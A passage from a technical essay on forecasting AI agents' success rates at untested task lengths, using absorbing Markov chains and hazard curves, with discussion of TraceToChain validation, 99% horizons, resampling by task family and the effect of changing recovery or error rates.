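Real runs agree less often than this, but the problem remains. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* proves that if runs share a hidden condition such as task difficulty, the chance that k runs all succeed is at least the average success rate raised to the power k. For two runs, the difference equals the variance of the success rate between tasks. Suppose an agent passes half of all runs and passes both of two runs on 40% of tasks, rather than the 25% expected if runs were independent. The correlation between runs is then 0.6, and eight runs of one task give about as much information about the average success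 rate as 1.5 independent runs.

The likelihood can take this into account. If the branch belongs to the task, k passes in m runs contribute

w p₁ᵏ(1 − p₁)ᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − w) p₂ᵏ(1 − p₂)ᵐ⁻ᵏ

where p₁ = exp(−f₁L) and p₂ = exp(−f₂L). If the branch instead arises by chance in each run, the contribution is S(L)ᵏ(1 − S(L))ᵐ⁻ᵏ. Under the mixture fitted above, eight passes in eight runs of a one-hour task are about 30 times as likely if the branch belongs to the task.

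Similar tasks can also share difficulty. If both eight-hour passes in the worked example came from variants of one task, the case for the mixture would rest largely on that task. Resampling by family takes this into account:

1. Group tasks that are variants of one another into families.
2. Draw families at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Keep all the tasks and runs of each family together.
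3. Refit every candidate curve, using several starting points.
4. Repeat about a thousand times, and record the success rates at the lengths of interest and which curve wins.

The spread of the recorded success rates gives confidence intervals. If the comparison selects the exponential in a third of the samples, the choice of curve remains uncertain. The modeller should also check families with unusual results by leaving each one out and predicting its results from the rest.

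### TraceToChain

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (April 2026) presents TraceToChain, the most direct application of absorbing chains to agents so far. The software accepts a fitted chain only if it passes two tests.

The first test, a first-passage test, compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the distribution the chain predicts. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves. The second test checks for memory by fitting another chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states instead of one. It rejects the original chain if the larger one has a lower AIC.

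*Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports three checks on simulated runs:

| Simulated data | First-passage test | Memory test | Accepted overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 sets of 300 runs in which only the current state matters | passed | passed | 30 of 30 |
| 15 sets in which the last two states matter | passed all 15 | rejected all 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 7 sets imitating agent frameworks, tested on held-out runs | passed all 7 | passed all 7 | 7 of 7 |

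The first-passage test missed the extra memory every time because it uses only the finishing times of successful runs. If every working state has the same chances of success and failure, for example, the order in which the agent visits them has no effect on those times. In less extreme cases, a chain with the right average transition probabilities can still predict the finishing times closely. The memory test detects the extra memory because it uses the order of the states.

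The first-passage test also doesn't measure how often runs succeed, since it uses only successful ones. It isn't very sensitive either, since even if all 200 held-out runs in a set had succeeded, it would have rejected the chain only for a gap of at least about 10 percentage points.

The third row of the table reports the main validation. For each of seven frameworks, the researchers generated 400 runs, fitted a chain to half of them and used it to predict the other half. They compared the predicted and observed probabilities of success within a given number of steps. The largest error for each framework had a median of 0.048 across the seven and never exceeded 0.053. Chance alone would produce errors of about this size with 200 runs in each half.

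However, the runs were synthetic. The frameworks are named after real agent designs, such as ReAct and AutoGPT, but an absorbing chain generated every run, with noise added to the recorded features. The result shows that TraceToChain can recover a chain when one generated the data, but whether real agents behave like one remains untested.

Two features of TraceToChain could cause trouble with real agents. It adds one to every transition count so that no estimated probability is zero. With six working states, if runs have left a state 100 times without failing, that state still gets a failure probability of 1/108, or 0.9% per step. This is harmless for runs of ten steps but would badly distort predictions for runs of a thousand. TraceToChain also computes its confidence intervals by resampling individual runs, which makes them too narrow if several runs share a task.

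If the memory test rejects the chain, that doesn't necessarily mean that an agent's next state depends on states before the current one. When the data mix easy and hard tasks, past states improve the predictions even if each task follows a simple chain, because they help to show whether a run is on an easy or a hard task. Before adding states, a modeller should try fitting the chain separately to easier and harder tasks.

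### How a bad fit shows

Some problems are visible in the fitted parameters, and others only appear when the modeller changes the data or the starting values.

| Problem | How it shows |
| --- | --- |
| The algorithm stopped at a local maximum or too early | Different starting values give different likelihoods |
| The data can't determine the chain | Different starting values give the same likelihood and curve but different matrices |
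| There are too many phases | Two rates merge, or a branch's share shrinks to almost zero |
| The longest tasks are too short | The lowest failure rate goes to zero, so the curve levels off just beyond the data |
| A few failures on trivial tasks dominate | One branch's failure rate becomes extremely high, or removing those tasks changes the curve at long lengths |
| The curve has the wrong shape | The predictions are too high at several neighbouring lengths and too low at the next few |
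| Tasks of different lengths aren't comparable | Pass rates rise with length by more than chance allows |
| Runs share difficulty | Resampling families gives much wider intervals than resampling runs |
| One family decides the result | Leaving it out changes which curve wins |
| The recorded states miss something important | The memory test rejects the chain, or finishing times differ from the predictions |

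Trivial tasks can have a large effect on the fit. Under the exponential in the worked example, a single failure on a one-second task would lower the log-likelihood by 8.9, more than the difference between the two fits. Such a failure probably comes from a misread instruction or a broken tool, not from the hazard of a long run. If the model gives every run a 1% chance of failing at the outset, the same failure lowers the log-likelihood by only about 4.6, and the other parameters no longer have to change to accommodate it.

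## Predicting success at untested lengths and after a change to the agent

A fitted model is most useful for predicting cases that nobody has tested, such as tasks longer than any in the benchmark, short tasks on which an agent must almost never fail, and agents that their developers have just changed. But models that fit the same data can make very different predictions for all of these cases.

### One 50% horizon, many 99% horizons

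The six models in this table all have a 50% horizon of eight hours. The three parallel branches are the ones used earlier to approximate the Weibull curve. The last two rows are the clean/contaminated chain (q = 0.03, b = 0.05) with and without recovery. Scaling the chain to the eight-hour horizon makes one step equal to about 3 minutes of human time with recovery and 11 minutes without.

| Model | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success at 32 hours | Success at 160 hours |
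| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant hazard | 2.6 hours | 7 minutes | 6% | practically 0% |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 1.2 hours | 25 seconds | 20% | 1.5% |
| Logistic, β = 1 | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 20% | 5% |
| Three parallel branches | 1.2 hours | 2.5 minutes | 20% | 1% |
| Clean/contaminated, r = 0.25 | 2.7 hours | 15 minutes | 6% | practically 0% |
| Clean/contaminated, r = 0 | 3.9 hours | 47 minutes | 1% | practically 0% |

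The horizons differ by a factor of about three at 80% success and more than 100 at 99%. Curves that agree at long task lengths can still differ widely at short ones. The Weibull and logistic curves both predict 20% success at 32 hours, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 12. The three branches follow the Weibull curve closely at longer lengths, but their 99% horizon is six times the Weibull curve's, because a finite chain's hazard can't start at infinity as the Weibull curve's does.

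The 99% horizon also depends on the starting state. The chain with recovery has twice the 99% horizon of a constant-hazard model only because every run starts in the clean state rather than in the quasi-stationary distribution.

For the curves fitted to METR's data, Ord reports that the Weibull 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the logistic one, and he calls such horizons deeply uncertain. The ratio depends on the slopes. The average slope in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is about 0.6 per doubling of task length, or β = 0.87 in the units used here. With that slope, the logistic 99% horizon in the table would drop from 5 minutes to 2.4, and the Weibull horizon would be about a sixth of that.

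Hamilton estimated that telling the curves apart using easy tasks, with failure rates of around 0.01%, would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. At that rate, 10,000 tasks produce one failure on average. Slightly harder tasks are more informative. On one-minute tasks, an agent with an eight-hour horizon would fail 1.7% of the time under the Weibull curve and 0.2% under the logistic. With about 300 independent tasks, that gap would be two standard errors wide.

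METR (2026) also estimates that measuring 99% horizons requires about 300 tasks, but in each range of lengths. The tasks must be highly diverse, and far fewer than 1% of them can be broken or wrongly scored. If 2% were broken, no model could pass more than 98%, and every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

Occasional failures unrelated to task length have the same effect. If an agent with a constant hazard also has a 0.5% chance of failing at the start, its 99% horizon drops from 7 minutes to 3.5, and with a 1% chance it drops to zero.

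METR expects horizons at high reliability to follow a trend similar to the 50% and 80% horizons. That would hold if better models stretched the whole success curve to longer tasks. But a model could double its 50% horizon without becoming any less likely to misread a trivial instruction, in which case its 99% horizon might hardly improve.

### What a chain predicts about longer tasks

For long tasks, a phase-type model predicts that success falls exponentially with task length once the mix of states among surviving runs has settled. The settling time depends on the chain's longest relaxation time, which is how long the slowest-fading departure from the settled (quasi-stationary) mix takes to shrink to about 37% of its size. In the chain with recovery, this relaxation time is 2.6 steps, or 8 minutes on the table's scale.

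Success rates at two lengths well beyond the relaxation time are then enough to predict the rate at any longer length. The chain with recovery gives 71% at four hours and 50% at eight, so each further four hours multiplies the success rate by about 0.70. After six more four-hour periods, at 32 hours, the rate is 6%, as in the table.

We can also bound the prediction without knowing which states the runs are in. Let v be the right eigenvector that belongs to the decay parameter μ₁, with largest entry v_max and smallest entry v_min. Dividing v by v_min gives a column with no entry below 1, and dividing it by v_max gives one with no entry above 1. Applying Qᵐ to either column just multiplies it by μ₁ᵐ, so

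(v_min/v_max) μ₁ᵐ ≤ S(n + m)/S(n) ≤ (v_max/v_min) μ₁ᵐ

For the chain with recovery, v_max/v_min is 1.18. If half the runs survive eight hours, between 5.1% and 7.1% survive 32 hours, whatever the mix of clean and contaminated runs at eight hours.

In the step-budget set-up, the decay parameter limits how much a larger budget can help. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* shows that the gap between success within d steps and eventual success shrinks in proportion to μ₁ᵈ, apart from special cases with repeated eigenvalues. In the earlier example, with a 4% chance of finishing and a 1% chance of failing per step, the gap is 0.8 × 0.95ᵈ, so 86 steps bring the agent within one percentage point of its eventual success rate. The paper's seven chains need only three to nine steps, so they provide little evidence about agents that work for hundreds.

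These bounds assume that the fitted chain is right, and small errors in its final hazard accumulate as tasks get longer. With a constant hazard and an eight-hour half-life, success at 32 hours is 6%. Success falls to 4% if the hazard is 20% higher and rises to 11% if it is 20% lower.

A slow phase missing from the model can cause much larger prediction errors. If an agent's half-life is 320 hours on 5% of tasks and 7.4 hours on the rest, its 50% horizon is still eight hours.

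| Task length | Constant hazard | With the 5% of easy tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 hours | 70.7% | 70.4% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 26% |
| 32 hours | 6% | 9% |
| 160 hours | 0.0001% | 3.5% |

Detecting the difference at 16 hours would take about 5,000 independent tasks. At 160 hours, the two predictions differ by a factor of more than 30,000. The easy tasks contribute little to the curve until nearly all runs of the other tasks have failed, and after that they determine it. An unseen structure can also make the forecast too optimistic. The 25 stages in series, for example, looked perfect at 100 steps but had nearly always failed by 1,000.

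Agents seem to have slow phases. The longest recovery Duan and colleagues recorded took 78 steps, which is 30 times the relaxation time of the chain with r = 0.25.

Long tasks may also differ from short ones in ways that no single chain represents. In one of Zhao's arithmetic experiments, accuracy on the same first 24 steps fell by 9.4 points when the task grew from 24 to 36 steps, and by about another 3.4 points when it grew to 48, though the second drop is barely distinguishable from chance. A chain fitted to the 24-step tasks would have overestimated accuracy on even the first 24 steps of the longer ones.

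The gap between tested and untested tasks is wider still for agents on real work. METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR acknowledged at its release that it had relatively few tasks the latest models couldn't do. Beyond 30 hours, the chosen formula almost entirely determines the shape of the curve. METR also points out that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months involves collaboration. It is therefore unclear what a three-year horizon would mean, since the AI might or might not get the feedback that a manager gives a human employee.

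### The effect of changing one transition

Developers can use a fitted chain to estimate the effect of changing one part of an agent before they rerun a benchmark, which helps them decide whether the change is worth making. Cheung developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for ordinary software in 1980.

Suppose the change turns Q into Q + εΔ, where Δ records which transitions change and in what proportion, and ε is the size of the change. The new fundamental matrix is N′ = (I − Q − εΔ)⁻¹. Now write

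I − Q = (I − Q − εΔ) + εΔ

and multiply both sides by N′ on the left and N on the right. This gives

N′ = N + εN′ΔN

which is exact. If ε is small, N′ on the right-hand side is close to N. In the step-budget set-up, where eNR₊ is the probability of eventual success, we get

change in success ≈ ε·eNΔNR₊

Each factor has a plain meaning:

- eN lists how often a run is expected to visit each state.
- εΔ is the change in the transition probabilities out of those states.
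- NR₊ lists the probability of eventual success from each state.

If a change to the agent shifts probability ε from one of a state's destinations to another, the probability of success changes by ε times the expected number of visits to that state, times the difference in success probability between the two destinations. A change therefore matters most in states that runs visit often and where the next step strongly affects the chance of success.

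For example, if the clean/contaminated chain with recovery has a 1% chance per step of finishing the task from the clean state, a run that starts clean succeeds with probability 67% and spends an average of 6.7 steps contaminated. Adding a fallback tool that rescues one in five fatal failures and returns those runs to the clean state gives ε = 0.01. Each rescue raises a run's chance of success from zero to 67%, so the predicted gain is 6.7 × 0.01 × 0.67, or 4.4 percentage points. The exact gain is 4.8 points, because some runs need rescuing more than once.

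The approximation can be poor for larger changes. *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains* (2014) warns, in a related problem, that such linear approximations are only local and give no upper limit on the error. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* provides an error bound, but only if ε times the largest row sum of N times the largest row sum of Δ (ignoring signs) is below 1. This product is 0.73 for the fallback tool but 6.6 for halving the error probability in the survival chain, so the bound doesn't apply to the second change. The paper recommends using the formula only to choose which changes deserve a new benchmark run. With a chain this small, we can recompute N instead.

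### Errors, recovery or fatal failure?

Replacing R₊ with a column of ones in the same formula gives the effect on the mean time to failure. The next table compares three changes to the chain with q = 0.03, r = 0.25 and b = 0.05. When b falls, the runs that would have failed stay contaminated.

| Change | Mean steps to failure, first-order estimate | Mean steps to failure, exact | Survives 100 steps | Ends clean after 100 steps |
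| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 220 | 64% | 58% |
| Halve the error probability q | 320 | 420 | 79% | 75% |
| Double the recovery probability r | 387 | 387 | 77% | 73% |
| Halve the failure probability b | 313 | 407 | 79% | 71% |

The first-order estimate is exact for recovery because the expected number of contaminated steps stays at 20. For the other two changes, it gives only half the actual gain. Halving q doubles the time that runs spend clean, and halving b doubles the time they spend contaminated, so each improvement applies to twice as many steps as the estimate includes.

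All three changes help by similar amounts, but their ranking depends on the grader. Halving b helps more than doubling r if a run only has to survive to pass, but less if it also has to end clean, because halving b keeps runs going without repairing them.

The order also depends on the parameters. From the formula for the mean, (q + r + b)/(qb), the gains are:

- (r + b)/(qb) for halving q
- (r + q)/(qb) for halving b
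- r/(qb) for doubling r

Halving q raises the mean more than halving b does when b is larger than q, and less when q is larger. Doubling r always adds the least to the mean, and it adds nothing if the agent never recovers.

Success data can't determine the order, even with unlimited tasks. The three chains below are the ones from earlier that have identical survival functions.

| Mean steps to failure | Errs and recovers | Rarely errs, then fails fast | Errs at once, then lasts |
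| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 220 | 220 | 220 |
| Halve q | 420 | 437 | 223 |
| Double r | 387 | 220 | 220 |
| Halve b | 407 | 223 | 437 |

A developer who chose an intervention from the fitted curve alone could pick one that does almost nothing.

Equal proportional changes may not be equally easy to make, either. In Duan and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired a larger share of its errors than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If b is 0.05, r rose from about 0.04 to 0.10. With q = 0.03, this change alone would raise the mean time to failure from 81 steps to 118. Halving q for the older model would raise it to 143, but a developer may find it easier to more than double recovery than to halve the error rate.

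The hardest part of predicting success after a change to the agent is estimating how the change affects the transition probabilities. A tool that restores an agent to an earlier checkpoint, for example, may raise r for only some errors. The annotator in Wang and colleagues' study judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of 95 failed runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it. An independent judge that reads the evidence the agent ignored could have addressed 74% of the failures. These figures are judgments based on logs, since Wang and colleagues did not rerun the agents with either tool.

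### What to ask before trusting a forecast

A reader can ask for several checks, depending on what the forecast is about:

- *How many independent tasks are near the forecast length?* If there are none, the forecast depends on the formula. The forecaster should give the predictions of every curve that fits about as well, as in the first table of this section.
- *Can the model predict the longest tasks from shorter ones?* Leaving out all the longest tasks is a harder test than leaving out one task family at a time, as METR did. In the worked fit of 140 tasks, the exponential fitted to tasks of 30 minutes to two hours predicts 8% success at four hours and 0.6% at eight. The agent actually passed 20% and 10%.
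- *How many tasks are broken or wrongly scored?* For a 99% horizon, the share has to be far below 1%.
- *How long do the slowest errors last?* Logs should show this, including for errors still present when a run ended. If some last about as long as the runs, the final hazard is still a guess.
- *Are the early steps of long tasks as easy as those of short tasks?* Results at a fixed checkpoint in tasks of two lengths would show this.
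- *Does the chain pass tests on real logs?* *Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends reporting how the states were defined, how many there are, and the results of both its tests, and making no predictions if either test fails.
- *Did anyone measure the transitions after the change?* A short rerun can show whether q, r or b moved as expected and whether the others stayed the same. The forecaster can then recompute the chain with the measured values.
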